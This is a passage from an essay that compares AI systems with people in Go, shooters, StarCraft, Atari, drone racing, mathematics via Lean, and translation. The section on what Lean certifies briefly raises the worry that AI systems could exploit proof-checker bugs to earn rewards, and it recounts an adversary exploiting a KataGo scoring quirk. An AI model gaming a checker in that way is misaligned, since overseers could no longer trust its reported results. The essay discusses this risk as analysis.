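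People can also adapt during a match. Lee lost three games before winning the fourth, and Shin lost the first game to KataGo before winning the next two. The copy of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had fixed parameters, so it could lose to the same strategy hundreds of times. A program that kept learning between games might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this as a defence.

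On average, KataGo plays far better than any human, even though it mishandles a concept that a beginner can learn from a short explanation. For advice on an ordinary game, a club player should trust KataGo over any professional. If there is a large ring of stones on the board, the player should also count the empty points next to it.

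## Capture the Flag and the question of a fair match

Landgrebe and Smith's other main example of games that machines win is first-person shooters, in which players see through their character's eyes and aim at opponents in real time. A player with quick reactions and accurate aim can beat someone who makes better decisions. In Go, the speed of a player's hand doesn't affect how good a move is, so a win in a shooter resembles AlphaGo's only if it comes from strategy.

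Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. They described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and *Science* published the final paper in 2019. Two teams, usually of two players each, compete for five minutes. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and bringing it home while their own flag is there. Players can also tag opponents, which sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Each game has a new map, so memorising one doesn't help.

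### Rewards that evolve

Fifteen times a second, each agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It took 4,500 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the result, it learned nothing, because a single win or loss gives little information about which actions helped.

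They therefore gave each agent an internal reward. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own weight for every one of them. In an invented example, an agent could learn either of two styles of play:

| | Flags picked up | Flags captured | Reward, weights 1 and 1 | Reward, weights 0.2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing in | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
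| Escorting the carrier | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

With equal weights, reinforcement learning favours rushing in, although escorting captures twice as many flags. The agent can't learn from its own reward that escorting captures more flags, because rushing in earns a higher reward.

A second process adjusted the weights based only on winning. The researchers trained 30 agents together and regularly compared pairs of them. If one agent did too badly, it copied the other's network, reward weights and training settings, then occasionally raised or lowered a copied value by 20%. As training went on, the agents' weight for picking up a flag fell, while their reward for tagging an opponent and their penalty for conceding a flag doubled.

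The population also gave each agent varied teammates and opponents, which self-play does not. Agents that trained against copies of themselves, with Quake's standard points as their reward, never reached the level of strong human players.

Each agent in the population trained on about 450,000 games. At five minutes a game, that is 37,500 hours, or more than four years of continuous play. A graph in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) shows the agents overtaking average human players after about 100,000 games and strong players after about 180,000.

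### Forty players

The human baseline was 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each played two games against scripted bots and then seven with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. The players did not know which were which and were not allowed to talk to each other.

On maps that neither side had seen before, two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than two agents. A person beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and even then had a 5% chance of winning. Across all line-ups, the win probability was 74% for teams of agents, 52% for strong players and 43% for average ones, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Slashdot.

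"Strong" meant the best fifth of the group, or eight people. These results don't show how the agents would have done against Quake professionals, so they support a more modest claim than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol does.

### Speed, aim and strategy

The agents were faster and more accurate than the people. After an opponent came into view, agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, and people took 559. Agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts and people in 48%. People saw a sharper image and had finer controls, which probably explains why 17% of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'.

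To test how much this mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of the agents' tags at random. With their accuracy cut to 40%, below the human level, the agents still beat medium-strength scripted bots 90% of the time, down from 100%. They won more often than people did against the same bots, though their average margin in flags was about the same as people's. The test of speed was weaker because even the slowed agents were faster than people, who took 627 milliseconds on average to make a successful tag. Slowing the agents' average to 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds their win rate fell to 85%.

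The 2019 experiment is better evidence. Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that received every image 267 milliseconds late, which is about the reaction time of human video game players. Strong players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so most of their lead seems to have come from where they went and how they worked together. The delay didn't directly limit their aim, but if better aim had decided the games, the agents should have tagged opponents more often than people did.

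Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the original agents. On one fixed, complicated map, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours of practice. They studied the routes the agents used most, drew maps and talked to each other so that they could capture flags while avoiding those routes. Like the copy of KataGo that lost to the ring attack, the agents did not learn between games. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time and drew 6.3%. The preprint's main text gives this result but leaves the fixed-map result, which is just as informative, to the supplement.

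### StarCraft and Dota

Other teams defined a fair advantage differently. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and commands hundreds of units. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five heroes. The figures for AlphaStar come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, and those for OpenAI Five come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019).

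| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Lists of units, with full detail only inside a movable camera view | Data on everything its team can see, all at once |
| Speed | At most 22 actions in five seconds, with a delay of about 110 ms | Average reaction time of 217 ms |
| Rules | Full game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed, purchases scripted |
| Result | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

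AlphaStar played a more complete version of its game than OpenAI Five did, though OpenAI Five beat better opponents. Earlier StarCraft programs had executed tens of thousands of actions a minute, which allowed tactics no human could carry out. Vinyals and colleagues set AlphaStar's limits with advice from professional players, but concede that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness in such matches. They found that lowering the limit on actions made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but that raising it did too. They suggest that agents allowed more actions spent their training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

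Neither result shows how well the system would play against people who had time to study it. AlphaStar played anonymously online, so its opponents could not prepare, and Vinyals and colleagues say that their test did not directly measure weakness against prepared opponents. OpenAI did open its system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we leave out the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once, for a total of 42 losses.

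### Beating a games tester or beating the record

No opponent complicates the comparison in most Atari games, where a single player tries to get a high score. Since 2013, researchers have used several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, as a standard test of reinforcement learning. They usually report a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (tester − random)

"Random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "tester" is the score of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice on each game. DeepMind employed the tester for Mnih and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). A score above 100% therefore means outscoring a competent person who has just learned the game.

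People who play one game for years do far better than the tester. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the human world records for 58 games into the same formula and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%. When they replaced the tester's scores in the formula with the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

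Part of this gap could come from an unfair comparison, because record holders often played for several hours, while researchers usually stopped an agent after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions and removed the time limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, and its developers called this superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects the word because the tester scores so far below the best human player. These scores give some support to both views. The tester's scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and the others from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023).

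| Game | Tester | Agent57 | World record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 297,638 | 251,916 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 29,660 | 104,159 |
| Assault | 742 | 67,213 | 8,647 |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 23,072 | 82,058 |

In Amidar, Agent57 has a human-normalised score of 1,730% but reaches only 28% of the record. In Alien and Assault, it beats the record. It trained on 100 billion frames per game, which is more than 50 years of play. *Learnable Behavior Control* describes a newer agent that trained on a hundredth as many frames. In the first ten games alphabetically, each agent broke three records. The newer one scored 999,999 in Asterix, one point short of a fourth.

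Researchers are still making progress on the hardest games, particularly with agents that learn from a single continuous stream of play instead of many games running in parallel. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best results so far for such agents on a set of ten difficult games. The paper's agent, Wayfarer, discovers skills, such as crossing a room, and can then choose a whole skill as if it were one action. The gains were largest in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player may do many things right before scoring any points.

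### Minutes for people, weeks for networks

An agent that beats the tester has usually had far more practice. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) calculated that DeepMind's early Atari network had played each game for about 924 hours (38 days), compared with the tester's two hours. They argue that people learn a new game faster because they already know about objects, gravity and enemies, and can guess what a ladder is for.

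Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by making the knowledge useless to players. According to MIT Technology Review, they used a simple game based on Montezuma's Revenge, which forty people recruited online finished in about a minute without instructions. The researchers then changed how things looked, so that a ladder, for example, no longer looked like one, and altered some of the physics. As they removed different kinds of knowledge, the time people needed rose to more than 20 minutes. Hiding what counted as an object made the game so hard that many people refused to play, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

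The best learning algorithm took about 37 hours of play to finish the original game, and the changes usually didn't affect its performance. People were about 2,200 times faster on the original game and still roughly 100 times faster on the changed version that took them 20 minutes. So prior knowledge explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all. The rest is hard to interpret because a person who can't recognise a ladder still knows what a game is and that it probably has a goal.

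In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the opposite and gave the knowledge to a machine. Their program, EMPA, starts with the assumptions that a game contains objects, that some of them move or pursue goals, and that contact between two objects can have an effect. It searches for rules that explain what it has observed, plans how to produce contacts it has not yet seen, and uses the rules to predict the results of its actions.

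The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

Efficiency here is the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. In a game based on Zelda, a person who wins all five levels in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01. A standard deep network won four of the five in 100,000 steps, which gives 0.8 × 4/100,000, or 0.000032, so the person is about 300 times more efficient. Across the 90 games, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 and did better than them on about two thirds. The deep network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

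EMPA had a large advantage over both. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to make sense of a screen. It also described its guesses in the programming language that the games' designers had used, so the true rules were always among the possibilities. Tsividis and colleagues show that a machine given the right knowledge can learn simple games about as fast as people, but not how it could acquire that knowledge or what would happen in a game that the language can't describe.

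Deep networks without such built-in theories now also need much less practice than they used to. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) limited their agent, EfficientZero, to two hours of play per game, about as much as the tester had. EfficientZero learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Its mean human-normalised score over 26 games was 194%, but a few very high scores raised that figure. The median was 109%, so in a typical game it was about level with the tester.

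Two hours of play is still too little for machines to match the tester in some games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of four methods scored 1,205 in Alien and 292 in Amidar after two hours, about 17% of the tester's score in each. Agent57 easily beat the tester in both games, but after decades of play. Whether machines outperform people at Amidar therefore depends on how long each has practised. Researchers now use newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 to measure how quickly general-purpose models learn unfamiliar games.

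### Racing a real drone

An agent can get four years' worth of practice at Quake because a computer can run thousands of games at once. It also trains in the same game it will later play. A robot, by contrast, would break long before it had practised enough, so engineers train it in a simulator, which never matches the real world exactly.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) dealt with this problem in a race between small quadcopters. Its system, Swift, first learned to fly a seven-gate course in simulation. The researchers then flew the real drone around the course and recorded where its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added models of these errors to the simulator and trained Swift further there.

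Swift raced three champion pilots, who had a week to practise on the course, and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human one. The pilots steered by video from a camera on their drones. Swift's camera supplied only a quarter as many images per second as theirs, but Swift also used motion sensors and reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. Nobody repeated the races with Swift's reactions slowed to human speed, so good flying can't be separated from quick reactions as it was in Quake, where the agents were delayed.

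The margin was much smaller than in Go or Dota. Swift lost ten races, eight because it hit a gate or the other drone and two because it was slower. Human pilots can keep racing after a crash if their drone still works, but the researchers had not trained Swift to recover from one. Its vision system also relied on the course looking much as it had when they collected their data, so a change in the light could have made it less reliable, as it did with the defect detectors.

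## Mathematics as a game with an automatic checker

The third type in Landgrebe and Smith's taxonomy includes tasks that engineers can frame like games. They have taken this approach furthest in mathematics. To frame a task this way, an engineer defines the states a player can be in, the moves available in each state and the reward. A computer must be able to work out where each move leads and what reward it brings, because training can take millions of attempts.

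Theorem proving once looked poorly suited to reinforcement learning. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) argues that games are better tests of AI, partly because they have a long, smooth learning curve that suits reinforcement learning. A beginner at a video game scores a few points and gradually improves, while a beginner at theorem proving mostly produces failed proofs, and a program that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

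### AlphaTensor's game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor plays a game in which the aim is to do a calculation with as few multiplications as possible. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues described it in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). A similar game with two-digit numbers is small enough to play by hand. If the digits are a and b in the first number and c and d in the second, then

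(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd

The school method uses four multiplications: ac, ad, bc and bd. In the game, the state is what the player still has to produce for the hundreds, tens and units. A move multiplies a combination of a and b by a combination of c and d, then adds the product to any of the three columns or subtracts it from them. The player loses a point for each move, and the game ends when there is nothing left to produce.

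| Move | Hundreds left | Tens left | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ac | ad + bc | bd |
| Add (a + b)(c + d) to the tens | ac | −ac − bd | bd |
| Add ac to the hundreds, subtract it from the tens | 0 | −bd | bd |
| Add bd to the units, subtract it from the tens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three multiplications are enough to work out 23 × 41. The products are (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25, 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 1 = 3, so the tens are 25 − 8 − 3 = 14 and the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found this trick in 1960.

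AlphaTensor plays a game about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The game's state is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid with an entry for every combination of a number in the first matrix, a number in the second and a number in the answer. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. Each move subtracts a term built from three lists of 16 numbers, u, v and w. The term's entry at position (i, j, k) is u(i)v(j)w(k). The lists u and v determine what to multiply, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. If subtracting R such terms reduces the tensor to zero, the terms give a recipe for multiplying any two matrices of that size with R multiplications.

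Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices the way it is taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels takes 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, though only for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. The saving grows with size because each entry in the 4-by-4 matrix can itself be a block of a larger matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, AlphaTensor's method applies at six levels and takes 47⁶ multiplications, 22% fewer than the 49⁶ that Strassen's takes.

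AlphaTensor chose its moves with a network and a tree search, much like AlphaZero. It learned partly by trial and error and partly from tensors with known solutions, which the researchers made by adding random simple terms together.

Some of AlphaTensor's records were soon beaten. It had lowered the number of multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a recipe with 95. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93, with a recipe that also works in ordinary arithmetic, using a search method without a neural network. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a recipe with 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, where the 47-step recipe doesn't work. AlphaEvolve has general language models rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Framing a problem as a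 game lets a computer search for solutions, but training a system by reinforcement learning to play that game may not be the best way to search.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can use any of them, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

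Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an even number n is even. Lean displays a goal (n² is even) and the known facts (n is even). The user enters commands called tactics, each of which changes this state:

1. Unpack the definition of "even", so that n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Replace n in the goal, which becomes "(2k)² is even".
3. Offer 2k² as half of it, which leaves (2k)² = 2 × 2k² to prove.
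4. Call a tactic for routine algebra, which closes the goal.

If the user had offered k² in the third step, the goal would have become (2k)² = 2k², which is false unless k is zero, and the algebra tactic would have failed. At the end, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against the rules of logic. A badly written tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any wrong proof the tactic produces.

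Writing proofs this way used to be slow. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to put into a proof checker's language and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its system had written a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, since AI systems write long-winded proofs. One AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

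### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats Lean as a game. The state is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a tactic, and each tactic subtracts a point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them.

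AlphaProof's network learned first from computer code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, and finally through reinforcement learning. To deal with the beginner's problem, the researchers gave AlphaProof about 80 million Lean statements of varying difficulty, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Before answering the hardest problems, it also trained on variants of each one.

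In 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry system, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five of about 600 contestants had solved. But the contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. People had also translated the problems into Lean beforehand.

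### Language models and checked answers

AlphaProof can only write Lean. A general language model answers in ordinary words, and developers can train it by reinforcement learning too if a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of solutions to a problem whose answer is known. Each solution gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

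A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek trained one model this way without first giving it worked examples of such reasoning, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

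The method rewards a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. It also needs problems with known short answers, and research problems usually ask for a proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, says it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. If a model writes its proof in Lean, however, a program can check the whole argument, even for a problem that nobody has solved.

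### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis in 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most √x ln(x) / (8π) once x is above about 2,700. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most 1.1 million.

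On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

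Alpöge describes choosing the direction of the proof, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. One clue was an argument OpenAI had published, which resembled an older method for an analogous problem. Alpöge then guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the primes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on what followed: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The later steps rely heavily on a branch of number theory in which Alpöge admits to having little mastery. They link a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. A timeline Claude compiled suggests the work took about six weeks.

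The proof is therefore the work of a person and a machine, and no experiment shows what either would have done alone. Some indirect evidence suggests that both mattered. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and Claude had failed in an earlier attempt, though Anthropic reports that this attempt produced a different new result about the zeta function. But Claude may have improved between the two attempts, so its earlier failure doesn't show that it needed Alpöge.

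### Four thousand open problems

A single famous proof can't show how often a system succeeds. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is more useful for this, because the company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them:

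372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. That would make about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which settle a question with one suitable object. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

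OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Even if the withdrawals removed three whole problems from the count, the success rate would still be 9.2%. None of the three came with Lean code, but because they shared one error, they are weak evidence of how common errors are in the other manuscripts without Lean code.

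People score zero on these open problems by definition, because nobody has solved them. Solving 9.3% of them is therefore impressive, but it doesn't show that the model is better than mathematicians in general, who have solved many problems that the model might fail. The rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%, but we can't tell which result is better without knowing how hard each set was.

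The results were cheap. Most came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem with a result. The higher figure would pay a mathematician on an assumed salary of $80,000 for seven weeks. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, which is shared across its many other users. On these problems the machine was probably better and cheaper than people, as expected for the third type in the taxonomy.

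### How much of this is game-style training?

The public record doesn't establish that reinforcement learning did for mathematics what it had done for Go. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average amount of computing, the number of problems tried and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't describe how the company trained the model. Alpöge's account covers the search for the proof but not Claude's training.

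Rewards for checked answers probably contributed, given how much they improved DeepSeek's model. But AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, whereas a language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. Claude also used ideas from earlier mathematicians and worked with an expert who had prepared for this problem since student days. No published experiment separates the effects of the training text, the rewards, the computing time and the human guidance.

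These results are stronger evidence of breadth than AlphaZero's wins because the models are general, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game. Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a general model OpenAI released to the public, produced results in geometry, group theory, cryptography and several other fields. After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein used Claude to run an independent check, and used three companies' models to write a guide to the argument (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Searching for a proof, running software and explaining an argument are quite different tasks, though all of this work is still mathematics.

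Mowshowitz quotes a much broader prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including developing better AI. The range of mathematical results makes this plausible for tasks with a fast, cheap test. It is less clear for tasks such as cancer screening, where the test takes years and a wrong attempt can harm a patient.

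### What the checker certifies

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers and forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean would still accept it as well-formed. People would notice this mistake when every attempted proof failed. A mistake that made the theorem true but much easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

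The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, since Mathlib already contained a carefully checked statement of it. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, and a person would have to read those lines to be sure the statement is right. Sometimes the code proves less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

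The checker can also have faults. Xena mentions a recent bug in Lean that could have let a false proof through, and the worry that AI systems will exploit such bugs to earn rewards. The first adversary trained against KataGo similarly won by exploiting a quirk of the scoring rules. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities reduced this risk by using several checkers, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof.

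A correct proof may still explain very little to people, and mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could follow why. Alpöge decided not to post a written version of more than 250,000 pages. A version of the Lean proof posted five days after the first had only 76,000 lines, which suggests that most of the original length was unnecessary. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims that it leaves unproved, and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

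Proof checkers also don't measure how useful formalized mathematics will be to later mathematicians. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A library can contain only correct proofs and still have definitions that are awkward to build on.

A proof checker also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. A program could earn unlimited rewards by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 and so on. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed thousands of problems, but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* singles this one out as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. The research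 group Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, sorts them by how significant mathematicians think they are (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*).

Developers could train a model to predict such opinions and reward it for choosing problems that mathematicians would rate highly. But then Sutton's argument about learning from experts would apply again. The model might prove theorems far beyond any mathematician's ability while still choosing problems according to the raters' views of what matters. Developers could instead wait to see which theorems other mathematicians use, which needs no panel of judges but may take decades.

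## Natural language, which the taxonomy left out

Lean can check a proof without human judgment, but no program can settle whether a translation is good or an argument is convincing. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that deep learning achieves none of their three types of success when the input is natural language. They tested this claim on translation and on a puzzle about a cat and a mouse, and both tests look different now.

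### Why they excluded it

Their main example was the Transformer, a network that Google researchers had described in 2017 for translating English into German and French. According to Landgrebe and Smith, it encodes each sentence as a list of 1,024 numbers, which discards the relations between the words and everything outside the sentence. People use context even to understand a single sentence. For example, a reader who knows the Bible understands "In the beginning was the word" differently from one who doesn't.

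They were wrong about the words, because the Transformer gives each word or piece of a word its own list of 1,024 numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to update each list with information from all the others. But they were right about the wider context, since the system translated each sentence without using the ones around it.

They also thought that networks lacked prior knowledge. Infants know a lot about solid objects before they learn to talk, but a network starts without any such knowledge. In January 2019, Google Translate translated a German sentence about ordering a soldier called Mehl to run as "We have ordered flour to run", because *Mehl* is also the German word for flour. Its training data contained too few examples of surnames used without a title.

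The other two reasons apply to learned models in general. These models, including spam filters, can fail without warning on unfamiliar input, and they can't tell correlation from cause. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a network could detect that smoking and lung cancer go together, but couldn't determine how they are related unless its annotated training text described the relation.

### A score of 28.4

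The Transformer scored 28.4 out of 100 for English-to-German translation and 41.8 for English-to-French. Landgrebe and Smith called these scores low. They thought 75 to 85 was possible in theory and would match an average bilingual speaker.

The scores come from BLEU, a formula that compares a translation with a reference translation by a person:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", and two systems produce these versions:

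| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat caught the mouse because it was quick | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |
| The mouse was slow, so the cat caught it | 8/9 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The first version scores above Landgrebe and Smith's range for a good translation even though it gets the meaning wrong, while the second is correct but scores zero. Scores are less erratic when the formula pools matches from all the sentences in a test set, but it still measures similarity of wording rather than meaning.

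The BLEU target of 75 to 85 was a poor one. The 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, also tested a human translator, who scored about 35 against four reference translations and 26 against two. The texts were different, so we can't conclude that the Transformer translated as well as a person, but we can learn very little about how it compares with people from how far it scored below 75.

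BLEU has also become less useful as machine translation has improved. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Translation Benchmark* that a crude comparison with one acceptable translation is misleading when machine and human quality are close. Having people judge both the machine and human translations is a better test.

### Machines against professional translators

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, did this for 15 language pairs. The human baseline was a translation by professional translators. For most pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for translation from English:

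| Into | Professional translators | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The professional translators finished in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was the strongest system overall. Kocmi and colleagues had even chosen many of the texts because a program predicted they would be hard for machines to translate.

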